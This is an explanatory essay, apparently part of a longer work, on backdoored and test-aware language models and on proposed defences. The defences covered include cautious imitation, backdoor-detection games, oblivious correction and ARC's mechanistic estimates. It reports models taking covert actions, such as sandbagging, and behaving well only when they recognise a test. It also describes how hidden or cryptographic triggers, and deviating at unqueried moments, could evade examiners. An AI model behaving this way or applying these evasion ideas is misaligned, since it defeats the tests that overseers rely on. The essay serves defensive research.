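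There is also direct evidence that ordinary interventions can create triggers by accident. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing in good examples, by training on good examples afterwards, or by *inoculation prompting*, in which the model is told to behave badly during training and the instruction is later removed. The instruction is meant to account for the bad examples, so that the model is less likely to learn a general tendency to behave badly from them.

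*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested all three interventions. Some of the resulting models showed no misalignment on standard tests but behaved badly when a prompt contained cues that resembled the bad training examples. Nobody had chosen these cues as a trigger. The interventions still helped, because they often removed the bad behaviour from ordinary prompts and made it less frequent even when the cues appeared.

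In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found similar "surprising backdoors" after inoculation prompting. Prompts that shared keywords with the training instruction, copied its structure or negated it could bring the unwanted behaviour back. A company might therefore cause the behaviour by adding an instruction against it, even if no training example contained that instruction.

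Another proposed method leaves fewer and weaker triggers. It trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, attaches them while the model learns its task, and then discards them. But the variants that kept more of the wanted behaviour also left more accidental triggers.

These accidental triggers are easier to investigate than a secret password, because developers know what instructions and examples they used and can test variations on them. They show that a trigger can arise without an attacker. But the training data in every case contained bad behaviour, so they don't show that a trigger would arise from good demonstrations alone.

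### When the trigger is not being tested

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Nobody has to plant this trigger, since artificial scenarios often look different from real use. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, anything that looks like real use is the trigger. Such a trigger could appear in almost none of the examiner's prompts but in nearly every message after deployment, so the guarantees for clean trials would no longer apply.

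Noticing a test does not by itself make the results misleading. Suppose the email assistant recognises a share r of its tests. If it misbehaves at rate q₁ when it recognises a test and at rate q₀ when it doesn't, the examiner will measure

r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₀

If the two rates are equal, the measurement is correct even if the assistant remarks during every test that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, never misbehaves on those and misbehaves on 2% of all other inputs, the examiner will measure a rate of 0.4%. In real use, where it rarely thinks it is being tested, the rate will be close to 2%.

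To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary how strongly the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Comparing the occasions when it mentions a test with those when it doesn't could mislead them, because the most artificial scenarios might also offer the strongest incentive to misbehave.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of evaluation, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that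 its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes a related experiment. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This also suggests that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, although suppressing a representation may disturb other parts of its reasoning.

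Both systems had gone through reinforcement learning, so neither is a pure imitator. But a pure imitator might also behave differently under observation, because people do. If the sales representative is more careful when she thinks her manager is reading, a faithful model of her will be more careful when a message looks like an inspection. This difference would give an examiner good reason to distrust the test results, but it would not show that the assistant deviates from the person it imitates.

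## Asking the demonstrator when candidate models disagree

Someone testing a single finished model has to find the trigger, or some trace of it, before the model does harm. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* avoids this search by keeping many candidate models and comparing their predictions on each message as it arrives. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this imitator very probably never does anything the demonstrator would never do, and that it queries her less and less often.

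### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator gives every candidate model a prior weight and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. For each new message, it then takes four steps:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and selects a *top set*. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. The engineers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
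2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with exactly that lowest probability.
4. If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action herself.

In symbols, for an action a in context s:

P(imitator takes a itself) = min over the top set of π(a | s)

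P(imitator asks) = 1 − Σ of these minimums over all actions

Only the demonstrator's own choices change the weights, so the imitator never treats its guesses as evidence about her.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because more candidates qualify for the top set. The set can never contain more than 1/α candidates. The nth candidate in the ranking weighs no more than any candidate above it, so it holds at most 1/n of the first n candidates' combined weight. It can qualify only if 1/n is at least α.

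### One faithful model and one deviating model

Suppose the email assistant has two candidates, a faithful model with weight 0.9 and a deviating one with weight 0.1. With α = 0.01, both are in the top set.

When a message doesn't contain the trigger, the two candidates give the same probability to every reply, so the minimum for each reply is that shared probability. These minimums add up to one, so the assistant never asks and replies as the sales representative would. The weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

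When a message does contain the trigger, the candidates have no reply in common:

| Reply | Faithful model | Deviating model | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attach the client list | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The minimums add up to zero, so the assistant is certain to ask. The representative writes a polite answer, which the deviating model had given zero probability. The deviating model's weight therefore falls to zero, and the faithful model's rises to one.

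The same thing happens if the weights are swapped, since the minimum doesn't depend on the candidates' weights. An imitator that instead followed the candidate with the most weight would leak the list. With α = 0.01, the faithful model stays in the top set even if the deviating one outweighs it 99 to 1. But with α = 0.2, a faithful model with weight 0.1 would drop out, and the assistant would leak the list without asking.

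Subtler deviations take longer to remove. Suppose the faithful model offers a discount 50% of the time and the deviating model does so 60% of the time when the trigger is present. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 50% for a discount and 40% for a refusal, so the assistant asks the demonstrator on the remaining 10% of trigger messages. Telling these rates apart takes about 265 answers, so the assistant would need about 2,650 trigger messages.

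### A thousand deviating models

Now suppose 1,000 deviating models, each with its own password, share the weight of 0.1. If α is no more than 0.0001, all of them are in the top set. When a message contains one of the passwords, one candidate predicts a leak and the other 1,000 predict a polite answer. The minimums are still zero, so the assistant asks the demonstrator, but the answer eliminates only one candidate.

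If every password eventually turns up, the representative has to answer 1,000 questions over a million messages, or one per thousand. If all the deviating models had the same trigger, a single answer would eliminate them all. The number of questions therefore depends on how many separate occasions the candidates disagree on. Eliminating a deviating model with a large weight takes no more questions than eliminating one with a small weight.

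In practice, an imitator would also ask many ordinary questions while learning how the demonstrator behaves. Cohen and colleagues simulated this with a travel agent who chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of her preferences. It asked her an average of 487 times over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which would have required a recommendation. In 20 runs, no client received recommendations bad enough to make them quit.

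The simulation also shows how the minimum rule works when behaviour is random. After 1,000 steps of one run, the true model gave one choice of features a probability of 22%, but another model in the top set gave it 11%. The imitator therefore made that choice itself only 11% of the time and left more decisions to the travel agent. None of the candidates had a hidden trigger, so the simulation tests how quickly the questions become rare but not how well the method handles deviating models.

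### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, and the guarantees depend on its prior weight, w. The chance that the true policy stays in the top set forever is at least

1 − α/w

With w = 0.9 and α = 0.01, this is about 98.9%. The reciprocal of the true policy's weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average as answers come in, so by a standard inequality the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. If it never does, the true policy's weight stays at or above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

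Another theorem limits the questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum over all time is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate, though it could still ask infinitely often. For example, θₜ = 1/√t satisfies a bound of this form and gives about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The cube appears because the proof bounds the squared disagreement between candidates on the answers the imitator sees, and the imitator sees an answer only with probability θₜ.

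The bound is very loose. For the email assistant with two candidates and two possible replies, the right-hand side is about 77 million, although one question is enough. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound also grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest an initial period in which the demonstrator takes every action, which would usually raise the true policy's weight before the imitator acts alone.

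The main safety theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time. It assumes the environment is *fair*, meaning that an action has the same consequences whoever chose it. If the true policy is in the top set, the imitator is no more likely to choose any given action itself than the demonstrator would be, and with probability θₜ it lets her choose. Any action is therefore at most (1 + θₜ) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

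Suppose a bad event within t steps has probability r under the demonstrator and q under the imitator, counting only cases where the true policy has stayed in the top set. The proof shows that

r ≥ q × exp( −(t²S/q)^(1/3) )

where S is the right-hand side of the bound on questions. If r is zero, q must be zero too. If the sales representative would never attach the client list, the chance that the assistant ever does so is therefore at most α/w, or about 1.1% in the two-candidate example. Lowering α to one in a million reduces it to about one in 900,000.

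The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause. Over 10,000 messages in the same example, this inequality guarantees that q is below 1% only if r is below about 10^−400,000. An actual imitator may do far better, but the theorem offers no useful protection against, say, a mistake that the representative makes once in a million messages.

Choosing α is also hard. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w for a real person. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman constructed a case where the method fails if α is too high. The case has ten billion equally weighted candidates, and all but the faithful one deviate on the same trigger. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 candidates and almost certainly excludes the faithful model. When the trigger arrives, the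 10,000 agree and the imitator deviates without asking. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every candidate, so the faithful model disagrees with the rest and the imitator asks the demonstrator.

### Why the finite-sample result still holds

No set of demonstrations without the trigger can separate the faithful model from the deviating one, and the method does not change that. After a million ordinary messages, the weights in the first example are still 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator learns which candidate is faithful only when the candidates disagree on a message and the demonstrator answers it.

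This works even for triggers that nobody could have produced earlier. If someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 and a client pastes them into an email, the email contains the trigger. The imitator runs both candidates on it and finds that their predictions differ, without factoring anything or reading any weights. Likewise, if a backdoor depends on a digital signature, the imitator would ask the demonstrator as soon as a validly signed message arrived.

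The protection comes from keeping a faithful candidate in the top set. A company that bought a single model from a supplier would have nothing to compare it with.

### How many questions deviating models could cause

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described a case in which the imitator has to ask an enormous number of questions. There are N candidate models and N decisions. On one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the deviating candidates predict the same catastrophic action and only the faithful one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a single deviating candidate disagrees with the rest. Because one candidate always disagrees with the others and the imitator can't tell when that candidate is right, it has to ask every time. If the candidates start with equal weights, the number of questions is about 1/w.

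Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought the case was unrealistic. At first, many of the candidates would predict the demonstrator badly, and each answer might eliminate half of the pool. Twenty such answers would reduce a million candidates to one. He expected slow progress only after this stage, when the remaining candidates all predicted her well but some would deviate later.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a related method that makes the cost clearer. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of the deviating models and δ a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. For a demonstrator who never acts at random and has two possible actions, the imitator acts without asking if the candidates that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than ε, or if no candidate favours the other action. Otherwise it asks. Each answer roughly halves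 the remaining weight until that weight is close to ε. After that, each answer eliminates at least one candidate, and each candidate weighs at least δ because the method discards lighter ones at the start. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for such demonstrators, and expected something like ε²/δ² for demonstrators who act at random. Here ε is the total weight of all deviating models, and δ is the least weight the true model might have. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. Asking 2^100 questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

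His reason concerned program length, which is again the disagreement about prior odds. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised to find the intended model 100 bits longer than an effective deviating one. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter, since a deviating model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to deviate.

Cohen also argued that a bad ratio might not require so many questions. Even if one deviating model has 2^100 times the weight of the faithful one, a single answer can eliminate it. Christiano replied that if one deviating model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be about 2^100 deviating models that are also shorter than the intended one, because one could add bits to the shortest. These would add questions only if the extra bits changed when the models deviated. Copies that differed only in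 meaningless bits would deviate together, so a single answer would remove them all.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when the models would deviate. Cohen expected many of them to pick the same important moments, so that one answer from the demonstrator would eliminate them together. Deviating at different moments would use up the questions the demonstrator was willing to answer and help the models that deviated later, but an agent inside one model gains nothing by getting its own model eliminated to help the others. Christiano answered that a competent agent would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. If the demonstrator could answer only a billion questions and there were two billion such models, some of them should find a moment to deviate when the imitator didn't ask.

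Cohen replied that the imitator asks because a model has deviated, not because it has a list of moments to check. With a small enough α, the deviation itself causes the question. This seems right as a defence of the method's safety, but it doesn't show that the demonstrator could answer all the questions. The guarantee would no longer hold if she stopped answering after a billion questions, or if the engineers raised α to reduce her workload.

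### Running many models or only one

Computation may be an even greater obstacle. The top set can contain up to 1/α candidates, so with α = 0.0001 the assistant might have to run 10,000 models for every word. Christiano pointed out that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most plausible hypothesis, and that efficient methods will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. He estimated that running all the candidates Kosoy's method needs would multiply the computation required to use the model by ε/δ, which might be 2^100.

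Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise during training, to approximate a top set. Hubinger doubted this would work, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If they all learned the same deviation, they would agree on the trigger inputs and the imitator would not ask the demonstrator. Cohen accepted that such networks may make correlated errors, and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning, in which the learner keeps track of every candidate.

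Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Menda and colleagues (2019) that used a simpler version of the idea. Their imitator hands control to the demonstrator when several trained imitators disagree enough, and this made it more robust. But the tasks could restart after a failure, and the improvement doesn't show that a few networks would include a faithful one when the others share a hidden trigger.

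Kosoy also noted that the method controls only the imitator's outputs, so it would not stop a candidate model from affecting the world through physical side effects of its computation.

### When the demonstrator is not available

The imitator's safety also depends on someone answering its questions in time. An email assistant can usually hold a message until the sales representative returns, but a program that drives a car may have to act within a second.

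Many imitators might also need help at once. If the factors of RSA-2048 appeared on the news, every assistant with a candidate model that reacts to them might stop to ask for help on the same day. Christiano asked whether it is safe to wait, or whether all the well-behaved systems would block at the same moment. Kosoy thought the danger could be reduced by starting with one AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots that all need oversight. This postpones the problem, because somebody would still have to decide how later systems should act while waiting for an answer.

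### A cautious base policy for reinforcement learning

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues use the same imitator to restrain a reinforcement learner. They show that the usual penalty for deviating from an imitative base policy can fail if that policy is an ordinary weighted average of candidate models.

The proof constructs a deviating model by adding a short instruction to any candidate, telling it to pursue maximum reward after some simple event that has never happened before. If the addition takes k bits, the new candidate has at least 2^−k times the original's weight, and this ratio stays the same however many demonstrations arrive before the event. The weighted average of the candidates therefore keeps some probability on reward-seeking behaviour, even if no demonstrator would act that way. Once the event happens, a reinforcement learner can adopt this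 behaviour for a total penalty of about k bits, however long the behaviour continues.

Taking the minimum closes this gap. If the true policy is in the top set and gives an action zero probability, the cautious imitator does too, and the penalty for that action is infinite. More generally, if a learner's penalty relative to the cautious imitator is within a given limit, its penalty relative to the demonstrator is too. But taking the minimum also means the learner must sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

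An experiment in the same paper shows how a learner can exploit the ordinary kind of base policy. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a second program learned to play the teacher. The program earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but there was a fixed limit on how far it could stray, over a whole conversation, from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher. It learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a middling score. Another model compared the conversations, and 89% of the time it preferred those with the original Mixtral as teacher to those with the program trained under the looser of the two limits tested.

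Cohen and colleagues could not run the corresponding test with the cautious imitator, because nobody knows a practical way to approximate it. They think a group of separately trained models might be a step toward one. But they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

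## Catching or removing a deviation without finding its trigger first

A company that buys a single finished email assistant can't compare candidate models, but it might not need to find the trigger in advance. It could check each message as it arrives, replace the assistant's answer with one calculated from its answers to other messages, or estimate from the weights how often the assistant will misbehave.

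### A game in which the defender holds the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger on arrival. They use a game about functions that answer yes or no, all from a class that both players know:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input from that distribution.
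3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on more random inputs, but never gets the honest function to compare it with. A defender who only guesses wins half the time.

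It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that answers yes only there, and an altered function that answers yes only at some other random place. This would remove a backdoor from f instead of adding one. Whether given f or the altered function, the defender would almost always see a function with one yes at a random place and an input on which it answers no, so no defender could do better than guess.

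### Catching the trigger by a vote

Suppose a simpler assistant decides only whether an order gets free delivery. Order weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and the honest rule gives free delivery from 500 kilograms up. The class also contains rules that make exceptions within one band of weights. The randomly chosen trigger is 217.3 kilograms, so the attacker adds free delivery for orders in a one-gram band around that weight. The altered rule differs from the honest one on one order in a million.

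The defender receives the altered rule and an order of 217.3 kilograms. The defender draws 1,000 random weights, runs the rule on each, and predicts that the order should get the same answer as the closest weight. The chance that any of the 1,000 falls inside the band is about 0.1%, so the prediction is almost certainly "no free delivery". The rule grants free delivery, and this mismatch reveals the trigger. The defender repeats the test with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that one unlucky sample doesn't decide the result. With the honest rule, the vote would be unreliable only for orders very close to 500 kilograms.

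More samples would not always help. Among ten million random weights, about ten would fall inside the band, and the vote would reproduce the deviation. The defence works only if the class is simple enough to learn from a sample that usually misses the deviation.

The *VC dimension* measures how simple a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can give every possible combination of answers. Rules with one threshold and one band of exceptions can give any combination of answers to three weights. They can't answer yes, no, yes, no to four weights in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 3.

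With unlimited computing power, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

1 − constant × VC dimension × ε

or one half, if that is larger. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a better predictor than the closest weight, and the constants in their proof put the chance of failure at about 15 × VC dimension × ε or less. For the delivery rules, that is 0.0045%. They get nearly the same guarantee by averaging over all the functions in the class, with more weight on those that resemble the suspect one.

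Rarity defeats random testing, but it helps this defender, because a deviation on one input in a billion is more unusual in a simple rule than a deviation on one in a thousand. The defence fails if the class can memorise arbitrary facts. An attacker can flip one entry in a table of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no entries, and the table will look just as arbitrary as before.

Large neural networks can memorise a great deal, so their VC dimension can be very large. For a VC dimension of ten billion, these constants guarantee a failure rate of 1% only if the deviation affects fewer than one input in 15 trillion. Each vote would also require about three trillion runs of the model.

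### What a feasible defender can do

The predictor in that proof takes exponential time, so it would be impractical even for fairly small classes. A feasible defence exists if the class is *efficiently learnable*. This means that a polynomial-time program can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, return a rule that is nearly always right. The defender uses this program to make the predictions, and votes as before.

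Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and each path through them ends in an answer. If the inputs are random bits, one input in 2^k follows a given path of k questions. In a tree with 1,000 paths, fewer than one input in a million follows a path of 30 or more questions.

Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most one in every 2^60 inputs. If the trigger follows a path of a questions in the honest tree and b questions in the altered one, at least one in every 2^(a+b) inputs follows both paths, and the trees disagree on all such inputs. So a + b must be at least 60. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 30, and b must then be above 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once, count the questions and report a trigger if there are 30 or more. This test needs no samples, and it works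 because the defender looks at how the tree reaches its answer.

If one-way functions and the indistinguishability obfuscation described earlier exist, no such method works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no feasible defender can do appreciably better than guessing against this class. In the earlier white-box results, the backdoor was hidden from examiners who did not have the trigger, whereas here the defender is given the trigger input and still can't recognise it as the trigger.

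In the proof, the honest function's answers look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. Cryptographers can "puncture" such a key at one input. The punctured key still gives every other answer, but the missing one looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. The proof then makes two changes:

- It replaces the full key with one punctured at the trigger and stores the missing answer separately. The function still gives the same answer on every input, so after scrambling nobody can feasibly notice the change.
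- It flips the stored answer. To notice this, a defender would have to know what the missing answer should have been, and it looks like a coin toss.

Nobody could learn to predict the answers of the honest function in this proof, but a sales representative's replies are much more regular. A leaked client list would also look wrong to most people who read the outgoing message, whereas a wrong yes in the proof looks the same as a right one. The theorem rules out a defence that works on every circuit, but a defence could still work on imitators of people.

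### Whether an internal agent would use a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they point out a flaw in the analogy. Their attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, while an agent inside the network would not have to, because its deviation would arise from the network's architecture and training data.

This matters most for the vote, where the defender trains new models on the suspect assistant's ordinary replies and relies on them to behave normally on the trigger. If ordinary training produced a deceptive agent once, similar training might do so again, and the new models would then deviate on the same messages. In the delivery example, this would be like the predictor adding the exception at 217.3 kilograms by itself, without any samples at that weight.

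The game also assumes that the trigger comes from a distribution the defender can sample. A random password meets this condition if the distribution includes messages containing random strings. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover inputs that the distribution never produces, such as news from 2030.

In another way, the game is too pessimistic, because the attacker may choose any function in the class, including scrambled circuits that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

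They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree method does. Such a defence might find the part of a network that detects that training is over, because that part would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. But a deviation does not always produce unusual activity. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. Each part of the formula receives every combination of values, each on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender looking for parts in a rare state would find none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form might expose the deviation, but nobody has a general method for doing this to a neural network.

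### Correcting an answer without knowing whether it is wrong

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can choose the trigger but not the correct answers, which nature determines. They compare their method to washing one's hands, which removes any germs present and otherwise does no harm.

Suppose the assistant quotes prices, and the correct price is $2 for each unit of product A plus $3 for each unit of product B. The assistant is right about at least 99% of random orders. But its supplier has made it quote $0 for 10 units of A and 20 of B, which should cost $80. When a client requests that order, the company asks the assistant about two random orders that lie on a straight line with it:

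| Order | Units of each product added to the client's order | Assistant's quote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 A and 40 B | 20 | $180 |
| 40 A and 50 B | 30 | $230 |

Ten more units of each product add $50, so one more unit of each adds $5. Taking away 20 units of each from the first order gives $180 − $100 = $80, the correct price.

The company repeats this with new random pairs until it has 15 estimates, then takes their median. It draws the pairs so that each order, on its own, is distributed like a random order. The assistant is therefore wrong about a given order with probability at most 1%, and about at least one order in a pair with probability at most 2%. The median can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 estimates are wrong, which has a probability below one in a billion.

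The company never uses the assistant's own quote for the client's order, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is or how well the supplier has hidden it, even with cryptography. The company needs only black-box access to the assistant.

The random orders have to be mostly far from the client's. If they were only small changes to it, a supplier could corrupt the quotes for every similar order with hardly any effect on the assistant's average accuracy. Picking points evenly along the line would also fail when there are many products. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one part in 2^100 of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre, but a point picked evenly along a radius would land there half the time. The supplier could corrupt that whole region unnoticed.

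Estimating from far away magnifies small errors. To guarantee a price within δ of the right one, Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs the assistant's ordinary quotes to be within δ/(20n), where n is the number of products. With 100 products, quotes accurate to one cent guarantee a corrected price only to within $20. In a refined version, the error grows with n^0.9 instead of n, ignoring constants, if the noise in the correct answers is not malicious. Unlike the basic method, this version needs some correctly labelled examples.

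### Which kinds of behaviour allow this

The same idea works for polynomials, which can include squares and products of the inputs. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 points on the line instead of two. But the error may grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

Goldwasser and colleagues also produce an entire clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are yes. The method requires every nonzero weight to be fairly large, which is true of decision trees with few questions on each path. It queries the suspect model to find which parities have nonzero weights, then estimates those weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. If the suspect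 model is accurate enough on average, the list of parities is almost certain to be the same whatever the attacker did, so the clean model inherits nothing from the attacker.

In each case the company can check the assistant's average accuracy on random examples, but it has to assume that the correct answers are close to the stated form. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region.

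Catching or removing a deviation without first finding its trigger requires assuming some structure in the correct answers. If they were an arbitrary table, knowing one would not help predict any other. Querying the suspect model would then be hardly more useful than learning from a similar number of labelled examples.

Nobody has shown that human behaviour in general has the structure this method needs. To correct the email assistant this way, the company would have to turn a client's message into several others, each looking like a random piece of ordinary mail, and then calculate the sales representative's reply to the original from her replies to those. This may be possible for a price calculation, but no known formula gives her answer to a complaint from her answers to unrelated messages. The company could reword the complaint instead, which might remove a trigger such as a password.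 But the new wording would stay close to the original, so a trigger such as an unusual combination of topics would survive.

### Estimating misbehaviour from a network's structure

Before releasing an assistant, engineers may also want to know how likely it is to do something disastrous. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how ARC hopes to calculate this from the network's structure when random tests would take too long.

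Suppose the assistant leaks the client list only when a message meets three conditions, and one message in a million meets each of them. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a leak is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

If a model deviates only when a message meets three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, finding a deviation by random testing would take about 10^18 messages. Engineers who knew the conditions could estimate the rate of each one separately, using about three million messages in total, and multiply the results. But they would need a good reason to believe the conditions are independent. If the same messages always met all three, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

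ARC wants estimates that are *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. If a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of zero, but a hundred test inputs all give 1, a sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as zero, unless something in the network's structure explained why the others should be 1 too. This rule suits the problem because a deviating model behaves well on tested inputs for reasons that don't extend to the trigger.

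The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture about how good such estimates can be. If engineers run a network on N random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do as well in about the same time:

average squared error ≤ average variance of the output / N

The method may use an explanation of the network's structure that is about as long as the network's description. ARC averages over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation written for one question could contain the answer. In a more practical version, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and uses about as much computation as the training does.

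ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network will, on networks with a lot of structure such as trained ones, do much better than sampling, but nobody has proved this.

### Results so far

During 2025, ARC developed mechanistic methods for several random mathematical problems, such as finding how often a random direction satisfies a list of random linear conditions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed result on networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network where every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer.

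Their method uses the weights and the known distribution of the inputs to calculate the means and correlations in the first layer, then does the same for each later layer. It does this without running any inputs through the network. It can also track *higher-order cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian one. Tracking more of them improves the estimate but takes longer.

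Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, this method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constants, where n is the number of units in a layer. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

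These networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, so they had learned nothing and contained no trigger. Training adds structure, and the method would need an explanation of that structure to handle it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained. An ARC researcher later wrote that the organisation still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding and using such structure. ARC has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

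Some evidence comes from more realistic models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling in the team's earlier work on rare outputs.

An estimate could match the squared error of sampling and still miss a rare trigger. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on one combination. Someone who guesses that the lock never opens is almost exactly right on average. If the assistant leaks the list on one message in a billion, a guess of zero misses the leak entirely, yet its squared error is 10^−18, a thousandth of the 10^−15 expected from a million random tests. To be useful here, an estimate has to be accurate relative to the true probability, as in the example with three conditions.

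### Why a cryptographic trigger is a hard case

*Competing with sampling* gives the factors of RSA-2048 as an example of a trigger that ARC's plan should eventually handle. Random messages almost never contain the factors, so a correct estimate of how often the assistant deviates on random messages would be practically zero, even if the assistant would deviate once somebody publishes them.

The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as messages that contain the factors of RSA-2048. The method would have to show from the weights that the assistant's check succeeds on all such messages and that a leak follows. This looks possible if the network plainly multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048. As with the pseudo-inputs described earlier, the engineers would still have to find the right description.

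Catching or removing a deviation without first finding its trigger looks much less feasible if the model's check for the trigger is scrambled, which is why ARC wants to record structure as training adds it. A company that receives only the finished assistant can't make that record.

Estimates of how often a model deviates can mislead when the trigger is a secret password. Suppose the weights contain only the password's 512-bit hash. A method that treats hashes as random would estimate that one message in 2^512 triggers the leak. That estimate would be good for ordinary clients' messages but very bad for messages from the person who chose the password. The weights may not show whether anyone chose one, because the hash of a chosen password looks like any other string of bits.

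ARC is willing to learn from samples what kinds of messages people send. The ARC researcher argues that training may have shaped a model to look good to its examiners, whereas nothing has shaped natural data that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary clients, but somebody who knows the password can wait to send it until the engineers have finished collecting their samples.
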